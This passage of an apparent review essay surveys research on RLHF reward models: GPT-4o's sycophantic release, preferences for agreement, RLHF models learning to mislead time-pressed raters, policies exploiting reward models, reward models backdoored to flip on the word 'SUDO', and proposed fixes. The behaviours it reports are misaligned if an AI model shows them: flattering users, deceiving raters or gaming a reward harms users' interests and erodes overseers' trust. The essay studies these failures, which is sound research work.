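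The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

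OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test against the old one, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

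The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because its measures (thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage) relied largely on the same kind of immediate approval as the new reward signal. If people approve of flattery when they read it, a flattering model will do well both in training and in the test.

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, then restored the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good, and to give expert testers' impressions more weight. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not commit to dropping thumbs-up data in either account. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, considered any use of such data risky, according to a comment reproduced in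 *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

The episode fits the mechanism in the television example but doesn't prove that thumbs-up data caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a test in which the company removed one change at a time.

### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic linked sycophancy to human feedback in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the annotator's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

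Another experiment compared two responses to each of 266 common misconceptions, one that agreed with it and one that explained why it was wrong. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 usually favoured the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the response that agreed 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

The raters were not the people who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain the human result. They compared two persuasive texts, without internet access, on subjects they might not know. Some approval of sycophantic answers may therefore come from raters being unable to check the facts rather than wanting to be agreed with. The agreeing responses were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

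*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) later found that the preference for agreement varies widely. The researchers used a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They measured the preference for agreement as how often the preferred response agreed more with the user than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less.

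| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of this preference for agreement is harmless, because people should prefer a response that agrees with a true statement. The worrying figure is the 23.4% for Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values across five countries, slightly preferred responses that agreed less with such claims. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so who was judging may not explain the whole difference. But thumbs-up ratings, like Arena votes, come from users judging replies to their own messages.

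Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement. But training can magnify a weak preference. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. If a reward model turned this difference into a general bonus for agreement, the bonus would be ln(35.5 / 24.9), or about 0.35. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would then multiply the odds of producing the more agreeable of two otherwise equal responses by about 35.

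Actual training is less predictable, because the reward model also favours other qualities. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. But some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

Evidence from ordinary use also suggests that people can approve of responses that conflict with their longer-term interests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. In data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations where this risk was moderate or severe received more thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers rated the risk from transcripts and usually couldn't observe what happened later, so the finding doesn't show that most of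 these users came to harm. However, some returned to say they regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them.

### When the rater can't check the answer

Raters could catch some errors without hindsight if they had more time or information. For example, a rater could check an answer about a short story by reading the whole story. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how raters judge when they have little time in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or ten minutes to judge a computer program.

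After RLHF, people approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often and its answers about the passages 6.0 or 9.4 points more often, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely improved. With a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, people accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers about the passages, up from 46.7% before RLHF. Wen and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made the model better at convincing people but not better at the task.

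However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the code. The training program cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was correct.

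They repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model, this time supplying the full passages and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the same setup but without the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

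The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally supply the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

Their correction also matters for hindsight feedback. Suppose customers who received the wrong television mark the chatbot's answer as bad. If the reward model's input includes the product details, the model can learn to penalise claims that contradict them. If the input is only the conversation, the model can't distinguish a true "B has 8K" from a false one, and can at best learn to penalise such claims in general.

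### The cost of waiting for outcomes

Real consequences are slow and expensive to collect. A developer may have to wait years to learn whether career advice was good, and by then the policy that gave it is obsolete. Many users will never report back. *Who's in Charge?* notes that people who regret following a chatbot's guidance may not return to the conversation to say so. Those who do return may also differ from those who don't.

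Outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose an insurance policy costs $300 a year and covers a loss of $50,000 that happens to 2% of people each year. Going without it costs $1,000 a year on average, so most people should buy it. But in any one year, 98% of those who go without are $300 better off than if they had bought it. If people judge the advice only by their own outcomes, "don't buy it" wins 98% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model scores it higher by ln 49, or about 3.89. Someone who knew the odds but not the outcome would have given a better label.

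As in the disk example, more labels wouldn't help, because wins don't show how much people gain or lose. In a simulator, unlike in real life, developers can run the same advice through a thousand possible years and show the rater the average cost.

Hindsight feedback is also a judgement made at one moment. In the shopping study, the median participant finished everything in under five minutes, so the second rating came only minutes after the first. That was long enough to learn that a feature was missing, but not whether the television broke after a year. A student might regret a difficult course during exams but be glad of it in their first job.

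When people give their judgement can also affect comparisons between AI systems. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared an AI that tried to build a relationship with its users to one that avoided doing so. People felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive while using the relationship-seeking AI, but this benefit shrank over repeated sessions and their long-term wellbeing did not improve. Mood ratings from early sessions would have favoured the relationship-seeking AI more strongly than ratings from later sessions, and neither would have shown that it had no lasting benefit.

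## Do reward models follow the intended preference or a surface pattern?

Even an annotator who knows all the consequences of a response usually records only which response was better, not why. The reward model is trained to predict this choice and can use any features that help. It may therefore rely on surface features, such as length or tone, that correlate with preferred responses in the data but that the developers did not mean to reward.

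A reward model can pick up a surface feature because the annotators used it. If people in a hurry choose the longer answer because it looks thorough, a model that scores longer answers higher has accurately copied a habit that the developers didn't want. A model can also pick up a feature that no annotator used but that happened to accompany the responses they chose. Researchers call this causal confusion. Clearer instructions or more time might change the annotators' habits, but removing a coincidence from the data takes more varied responses.

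A reward model can learn to favour long answers whether or not the annotators preferred them for their length. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that developers instruct annotators to choose more informative responses, which usually have more words. An annotator can follow this instruction without paying attention to length, and the reward model may still learn to favour long answers.

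### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons, which come from the same dataset but are not used in training. Suppose that in a set of mathematics comparisons, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and no incorrect solution does. A model that only detects boxes and a model that checks the reasoning will both be right about every held-out comparison.

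If annotators share a bias, a reward model that learns it can have higher held-out accuracy than one that learns the intended preference. Suppose hurried annotators compare 100 pairs, each with an accurate answer and a longer, less accurate one, and choose the longer answer 60 times. A model that always scores the more accurate answer higher matches 40 of the labels, while one that always scores the longer answer higher matches 60.

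To test whether a model relies on a feature, researchers have to change only that feature. If moving the box from the correct solution to the incorrect one reverses the model's choice, the model was relying on the box. This test doesn't show whether the model copied a habit of the annotators or learned to rely on the box through causal confusion. To tell these apart, researchers would also have to show the edited pair to annotators and see whether their choice changes.

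### Robots that learned from irrelevant measurements

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem in simulated robots. The researchers could write down the true reward for each task, so they knew which features mattered. One robot arm reached for a target, another fed a person with a spoon, and a third scratched an itch on a person's arm.

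The researchers used the true reward to decide which of two recorded attempts was better. They trained a small Bradley–Terry network on 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained a policy on the network's scores. The network's inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward, plus some irrelevant measurements, such as the angles and speeds of the arm's joints in the reaching task.

| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Policy's success with the learned reward | Policy's success with the true reward |
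|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the poor policy trained on it a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward, so reinforcement learning had not simply failed to find high-scoring behaviour. In the reaching task, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4, respectively.

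The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because the reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The weight did little harm to test accuracy, because none of the recorded attempts involved very fast spinning. But the policy could increase the speed far beyond anything in the data, until the speed term outweighed the rest of the reward.

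The feeding robot failed because of a relevant feature, the position of the spoon. In most recorded attempts the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards nearly always moved it closer. The model learned to reward the backward movement, and the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. Removing the irrelevant measurements greatly improved the reaching robot but didn't help the feeding robot.

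Tien and colleagues also added noise to the preferences, as inconsistent annotators would. The policies became much worse, though test accuracy stayed high. Reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than those with 98.5% that had trained on less data.

In another feeding experiment, the preferences depended on the food, but the reward model couldn't observe it. The trained robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either. The food was hidden context, like expertise in the disk example, but here the model put too much weight on the features it could observe, including some unrelated to the task. Missing context can therefore make a reward model rely on surface features as well as average over different preferences.

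These networks were tiny compared with a language model, so we can't use their failure rates to estimate how often chatbots' reward models fail. Test accuracy missed the problem because the test comparisons resembled the training data but the trained policy's behaviour did not, and the same reason applies to chatbots' reward models.

### Recording the reason for a choice

Developers could ask annotators for the reason behind each choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the labels fit a preference for large boxes and a preference for red boxes equally well. A note such as "because it picks up the large box" identifies size as the reason for the choice.

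Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a list of numbers ψ, which defines a direction. A second network turns each recorded attempt into a list φ of the same length. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that lies along the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ(reason) = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ(rest) = φ − φ(reason)

The reason and everything else contribute separately to the reward. The usual Bradley–Terry loss applies only to the reason's contribution, so the reason has to explain the choice. A second loss penalises the squared difference between the two attempts' contributions from everything else. A looser version only requires the difference in the reason's contribution to be larger than the difference in the contribution from everything else.

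Suppose the large red box currently gets 1 point for size and 1 for colour, and the small blue box gets 0 for each. Ordinary training would widen the total gap of 2 and could do so through either feature. If size lies along the direction of the reason and colour doesn't, ReCouPLe widens the gap in size, and its second loss pushes the gap in colour towards 0.

Hwang and colleagues tested the reward model on comparisons with the colours swapped and on new tasks. They report that it was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines when such patterns changed, and that policy performance on new tasks was up to twice as high.

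The losses can't guarantee this result, though. If the large box is red in every comparison, a network that placed redness along the "large" direction would satisfy them equally well. Success then depends on other comparisons separating size from colour, or on size being easier for the network to represent along that direction. The method also works only if the stated reasons are the real ones, and people who construct a preference while answering may construct the reason too.

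### Rewording the prompt and the responses

RewardBench is a standard test of reward models for language models. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and a reward model's accuracy is how often it scores the better one higher. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered these items in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They paraphrased some items and added typos to others. Some edits were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" after each line of a correct program and "# good" after each line of an incorrect one.

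The boxed-answer example comes from RewardBench's mathematics items, where the better solution always puts its final answer in a box and the worse one always gives it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so the format decided its choice in at least a fifth of the items. A model that relied only on format would have fallen close to zero, so this one was mostly using other features, probably including the reasoning. Annotators probably didn't judge solutions by the heading above the answer, so the model's use of format looks like causal confusion rather than a habit copied from them.

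Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on edited RewardBench items, and models of every size and type lost accuracy. On some edits, they did worse than chance. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original items lost its lead on 18 of the 28 edits. Choosing a reward model by its RewardBench accuracy might therefore lead a developer to the wrong one.

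The researchers also trained reward models of their own. The table gives the results for one that they trained in the standard way.

| Type of item | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | Points lost to paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

Except on safety items, paraphrasing caused a drop of only 5 to 7 points, far less than the average edit did. Much of the overall drop therefore comes from stranger edits that few users would make. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who uses a reward model to grade ordinary responses, but less so for one who uses it to train a policy, because the policy may learn to write strange text that scores well.

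Wu and colleagues then trained another model with an extra term in the loss, α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))², which penalises the model for scoring a response y to prompt x differently from its paraphrase y′. The total drop in accuracy on difficult chat items shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and the model also became more resistant to edits quite unlike paraphrases. Its accuracy on edited items was higher in every category except safety, but its accuracy on the original items was lower in every category.

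An edit can also change more than the researcher intended. Making a response vaguer, for instance, often changes its length. To reduce this problem, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a language model make a response broad and general, and also write a more concrete version of about the same length. Comparing these two versions shows the effect of vagueness with length roughly constant. Both are machine-written, so a reward model's general bias toward machine-written text would not affect the result.

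### Swapping the prompt

Length and tone are properties of the response, so a model can reward them without using the prompt. One way to check for this is to score the same two responses again under an unrelated prompt.

Suppose a reward model scores the longer Paris answer 1.10 points above the one-word answer. Now replace the question with "How long should I boil an egg?" Neither answer is any use, so the gap should almost vanish. If it is still 0.90, most of the original gap probably came from the text of the answers and not from how well they fitted the question. More generally, we can split a score into two parts:

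r(x, y) = g(y) + h(x, y)

Here g(y) is the average score of response y over many unrelated prompts, and h(x, y) is what remains when the prompt is x.

A large g is not always a mistake. A polite answer is better than an insulting one for almost any prompt, and instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whatever the user asked. The reward model has rarely trained on responses that don't fit their prompts, so its scores for them may be unreliable. So the split is better for finding pairs to inspect than for measuring how much of a model's reward is wrong.

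*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a related tool, a prompt decoder, which works back from a response towards its prompt. A question should be easier to infer from a response that answers it than from one that is merely well written. To test whether style affects the decoder, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, change the style of preferred responses while keeping their facts. Training a decoder took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card, so a developer could add such a check with little computing.

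### Inspecting a trained reward model

Researchers can also start from a finished reward model and work out which features it rewards. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) does this for two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Only the later model was trained on HH-RLHF.

A version of GPT-4 labelled every text in the dataset for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then estimated how many points each feature added to a text's score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same. The estimated effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 points in the earlier reward model to 2.09 in the later one, while the effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

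Training therefore moved the reward in the intended direction, although eloquent text still received extra reward. These estimates are correlations, so part of that extra reward may be due to a feature outside the list of 19. Revel and colleagues also warn that different language models may label the same text differently.

The later model scored the rejected response above the preferred one in 26% of the dataset's 160,800 pairs, although the paper's abstract gives this figure for pairs where the labelling model disagreed with the annotators.

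| Earlier model's choice | Later model's choice | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

"Right" in this table means only that the reward model agreed with the annotator, who may have been mistaken. GPT-4 found no difference between the responses in 73% of pairs. The last column must exclude these pairs, because agreement could not be so high if they were included. Where both reward models disagreed with the annotator, GPT-4 usually did too. The annotator may have chosen carelessly in these cases, or the three models may all be influenced by the same surface features.

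The 26% therefore does not measure how often the reward model was wrong. Annotators are often inconsistent, so a model that matched every label would have had to learn their mistakes. It also does not measure how well the model generalises, because the model had trained on this dataset.

Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell only from 74% to 71%. Tone had a detectable effect. When the preferred response became less positive, the odds that the model would stop agreeing with the annotator rose by 13%.

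*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for unreliable features inside the reward model. A reward model represents a response as a long list of numbers, each of which usually mixes several properties. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network, converts this list into a much longer one that is mostly zeros, so that each entry is more likely to represent a single property. The researchers edited responses until the reward model reversed its preference, then looked for entries in the longer list that had become unusually active.

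In one kind of edit, they found the words that most influenced the score and had GPT-4o reword them, repeating this until the preference flipped. In another, they added a warning to the better answer and a claim to be helpful and safe to the worse one. They also tested reward models that an attacker had trained to reverse their choices whenever the prompt contained the word "SUDO".

The sparse entries revealed these reversals much better than the original numbers did. Suppressing the suspicious entries corrected many of the wrong choices without retraining the reward model. But the researchers needed examples of the edits to find those entries, so a developer couldn't rely on the method to catch a kind of edit that nobody had tried.

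Repeating an edit until it works shows that a reversal is possible, but not how common it is. Some of the edits also changed more than surface wording. A gentle reply to someone who drank to feel better became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", and an annotator might have liked that version less too. Likewise, a reader who can't check the facts has some reason to take a warning seriously. We would need human judgements of the edited texts to know which reversals were mistakes.

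### What happens when a policy exploits the mistake

A reward model that relies partly on surface features may still rank ordinary responses well. The harm often appears when developers train a policy to score highly on it. Suppose an answer becomes more useful as it grows to 300 words, then less useful beyond that because the reader has to search through it. If annotators only compared answers of up to 300 words, the rule "longer is better" would be correct every time, and a reward model that learned it would have perfect held-out accuracy.

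Let L be the length in units of 300 words, the true usefulness 2L − L², and the learned reward simply L.

| Length | Learned reward | True usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 300 words | 1 | 1 |
| 600 words | 2 | 0 |
| 900 words | 3 | −3 |

A policy whose responses start at 150 words improves at first, because reward and usefulness rise together. After 300 words, the reward keeps rising while usefulness falls. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that overoptimisation in real systems often follows this course. Early training improves the responses, but further training can make them repetitive or overcautious. In the earlier *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how overoptimisation changes with the size of the reward model.

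The usual defence, the KL penalty, limits good changes as well as bad ones, so Miao and colleagues propose a more selective penalty. They train a reward model to compress each response into a short internal description that keeps only information about preferences. Responses that exploited the reward model had descriptions far from those of the starting model's ordinary responses. The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets.

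The researchers use the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a response is from ordinary responses, accounting for how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. The policy loses reward when its responses are far from ordinary ones. The researchers also count a response as an outlier if less than 1% of ordinary responses would lie that far away, and they use the share of outliers as a warning during training.

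The evidence depends on GPT-4's judgement of which responses had exploited the reward model. A new and unusually good response might also be an outlier. Li and colleagues further object that compression alone can't guarantee the removal of a particular bias. If length helps to predict the labels, a model that keeps whatever predicts them may keep length too.

Any penalty that relies on a learned measure can itself be exploited. When Tien and colleagues penalised their robots for leaving the range of the training data, the policies exploited the network that estimated the penalty, and performance got even worse.

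### Training on edited pairs

Developers can try to correct the reward model instead of restraining the policy. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome, which does this with counterfactual pairs that show how a response would look if one of its features were different.

A language model first lists the features that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse on one of them while changing as little else as possible. In the longer Paris answer, it might replace only "Paris" with "Lyon". The original and edited answers form a new training pair, with the accurate one marked as preferred. They have almost the same length and tone, so the reward model can lower its loss on this pair only by responding to accuracy.

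Crome next trains the model to ignore surface differences by putting two answers under an unrelated question and labelling them as a tie. For example, the two original Paris answers still differ in length under the question about boiling an egg, but neither is helpful. The loss for a tie is lowest when both answers get the same score, so minimising it requires the model to stop giving points for length alone.

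Crome also puts the edited pairs under unrelated questions and labels them as ties, because an edit rarely changes only the intended quality. If the language model made an answer longer while making it clearer, training on that pair alone would teach the reward model to favour both changes. Under an unrelated question, the clearer answer is no better, but it is still longer, so training on the tie teaches the reward model not to reward length.

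Finally, an ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and Crome keeps those that the model is uncertain about or gets wrong. The final reward model trains on these pairs and the original comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, although their introduction also gives 4.5%. The largest gain was 13.2%, on safety items. The model was also more robust than competing models on reWordBench.

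Crome requires a decision about which features ought to matter, though nobody has to list the surface features in advance. Srivastava and colleagues have a language model choose the features that ought to matter. If that model treats a confident tone as part of accuracy, the new pairs will teach the reward model to favour confidence.

They also assume that the same features would determine an answer's quality if someone else did the labelling. This is usually reasonable for accuracy but often not for detail, since the curious reader and the person filling in a form want different amounts of detail in an answer about Paris. Crome can stop a reward model from confusing detail with length, but it doesn't provide information about which users want detail.

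The tie labels can also be wrong, because a polite answer is better than an insulting one even if neither addresses the question. The gain on safety items suggests that any such errors did no serious damage there.

Other repairs need different information. Li and colleagues name a bias b, such as length, format or sycophancy, and train the reward model to maximise:

I(choice; prompt and responses) − λ I(choice; b)

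I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity carries about another, and λ sets the strength of the correction. This method can remove complicated relationships as well as simple ones, but only for biases that somebody has thought of. It may also remove useful evidence. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward that carries no information about length can't fully reflect how informative an answer is.

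Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to keep surface patterns out of the reward without having to name them. Their method, CausalRM, divides the reward model's internal description of a response into two parts and calculates the reward from one of them. A separate network predicts preferences from the other part, and training changes that part until the predictions fail.

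This should leave only irrelevant information in the unused part, but the used part may still contain irrelevant information such as length, which predicts preferences if annotators tended to choose longer answers. Yang and colleagues report less sensitivity to length and sycophancy, so limiting how much information the used part can hold may help in practice. Still, if two features always occur together in the comparisons, the labels can't show which one mattered. Developers have to learn that from annotators' reasons, a list of known biases or a judgement about what makes an answer good.

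### Where reward models generalise well

This evidence does not show that reward models mostly learn surface patterns. By March 2025, the best ones exceeded 95% accuracy on RewardBench, and the format swap suggests that even a model with a clear weakness based most of its choices on other information.

Wu and colleagues trained their standard model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations with no examples specifically about safety, programming or arithmetic. Yet the model reached 84.6% on safety items and 86.6% on reasoning items. The boxed answers may have raised the reasoning score, but after the edits the model was still right 75.3% and 65.9% of the time, well above chance. A model that had learned only the style of good conversation would be unlikely to do so well.

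Wu and colleagues also sampled 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one their paraphrase-trained reward model scored highest, then trained a policy on responses chosen this way. Across these tests, the results beat the starting model's responses in 60–80% of comparisons and those obtained with a standard reward model in up to 59%. The judge was the same language model that had written the training paraphrases, so it may have favoured text like its own. Controlling for length did not change the results much.

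Choosing the best of 64 responses is fairly mild optimisation, because it can move the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of at most ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gold score turned negative only beyond a KL divergence of about 200. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but it helps explain how the same kind of reward model can pick good answers from a list and still be a poor target for long training.

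## Do reward models use context when they are given it?

The disk question has no single best answer because neither the prompt nor the preference record shows whether the reader is an expert. Developers could supply that information to a context-conditioned reward model, which takes a description of the user, the purpose or the criterion along with the prompt and response. The model could then score the bare command higher for experts and the explained command higher for beginners.

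Describing the context helps only if it changes the reward model's scores in the right way. In tests between 2024 and 2026, most reward models responded to a clearly stated context, but often too weakly. Small models responded far less when they had to infer a person's preferences from that person's earlier choices.

### Judging within a context and guessing the context

Pitis and colleagues treat the utility of a response as dependent on what the user wants, which they call the intent. The prompt reveals the intent only partly, so an annotator has to guess it from the prompt and choose accordingly. Extra context narrows the range of plausible intents.

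Let Δ(z) be the true score gap between two responses in context z, and p(z) the probability of that context given the prompt. The true average gap is the sum of p(z)Δ(z) over all contexts. A reward model has its own estimates of both quantities, Δ′(z) and p′(z). Adding and subtracting the sum of p(z)Δ′(z) splits the model's error into two parts, which gives:

error in the average gap ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ(z) − Δ′(z)| + Σ |Δ′(z)| |p(z) − p′(z)|

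The first sum is the error in judging responses within each context. The second is the error in guessing the context, which counts for more where the model's score gap is large.

Suppose two contexts are equally likely, and response A is 2 points better in one and 2 points worse in the other, so the true average gap is 0. A model that estimates both gaps correctly but gives the contexts probabilities of 80% and 20% computes an average gap of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The first sum is 0 and the second is 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the whole error comes from the wrong context probabilities. The model would predict that A wins 77% of the time, but A wins half the time.

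The formula gives only an upper limit because errors can cancel. A model with the right probabilities but gaps of +3 and −3 would still give an average of 0, although its first sum is 1.

Even a correct average can be unhelpful to an individual user. For someone in the second context, the correct gap is −2, so the average of 0 is wrong by 2 points and a confident guess at the first context is wrong by 4. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training also does not generally recover this average, which represents expected utility, when context is hidden.

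More detailed context makes it easier to judge which response is better, but the context itself becomes harder to guess. In the extreme case, if the context were "The preferred response is A", judging would be trivial, but guessing the context would be as hard as finding the best answer. Pitis and colleagues expect useful contexts to lie between this extreme and no context, and suggest that annotators' time may be better spent describing context than ranking responses to ambiguous prompts.

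### A dataset in which context reverses the answer

If one response is better in nearly every context, an ordinary preference test can't show whether a model uses context. The models that Pitis and colleagues tested on Preference Bench, an earlier dataset with written criteria, were right 80–95% of the time even without seeing the criterion.

They therefore built a dataset in which every pair of responses comes with two contexts that call for opposite choices. In one example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response discusses nutrition and history, and the other discusses the food industry. The first is better for a student's nutrition project, and the second for a business competition. A model that ignores the context makes the same choice in both cases, so it scores 50%.

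The dataset has two versions. In the first, the context is a short criterion, such as including nutritional facts. In the second, it is a scenario describing the student's situation, and the model has to infer the criterion. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and responses. People checked 100 items from each version and agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

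| Model | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, before instruction tuning | 52% | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion | 52% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model after fine-tuning | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Every model used the context to some extent, and scenarios were harder than criteria. The last row shows the Mistral model after Pitis and colleagues trained it on about 34,000 examples, many of them from their own dataset. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same generator, which probably made the test easier for this model. On a separate dataset of responses written for different system prompts, fine-tuning raised accuracy with context from 67.9% to 78.7%.

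Models also sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues took ordinary comparisons from Preference Bench and added an instruction to reward bad answers. A model that followed the instruction should usually have disagreed with the original labels, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with them 86.5% of the time. The fine-tuned Mistral model agreed 29.3% of the time on Preference Bench but 51.8% of the time on Chatbot Arena comparisons. On the Arena comparisons, then, the same instruction cancelled the model's usual preference without reversing it.

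GPT-4 read the prompt and responses for 1,000 Arena comparisons and wrote a plausible context for each. Adding these contexts raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the person had preferred, accuracy rose to 90.9%. But GPT-4 could then describe a context that favoured the chosen response, so the higher figure doesn't measure the value of real context. The small gain when GPT-4 didn't see the person's choice suggests either that it guessed the context poorly or that many of the choices depended little on context.

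In a final experiment, GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test set as five imaginary users would. It also labelled a few training examples for each user and inferred a profile from them. Without a profile, the fine-tuned model agreed with the test labels 52.8% of the time. For one user it agreed only 31.3% of the time, because that user's preferences went against the model's usual assumptions. Overall agreement rose to 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. The same language model produced both the labels and the inferred profiles, so real people's choices may be harder to summarise.

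### Newer reward models and stated preferences

These scores describe models from 2024. More recently, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that express different preferences for the same task. Each task had four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents, which suits a short formal answer. Another asks for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention at a safety workshop, which suits a long casual one.

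All four responses appear with all four prompts, so a model that ranked the responses the same way for every prompt would pick the right response from a pair half the time and rank the right one first a quarter of the time.

| Test | Fixed ranking | Median of 24 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right response wins a pair | 50% | 60.6% | 70.0% |
| Right response ranks first of four | 25% | 37.0% | 49.3% |

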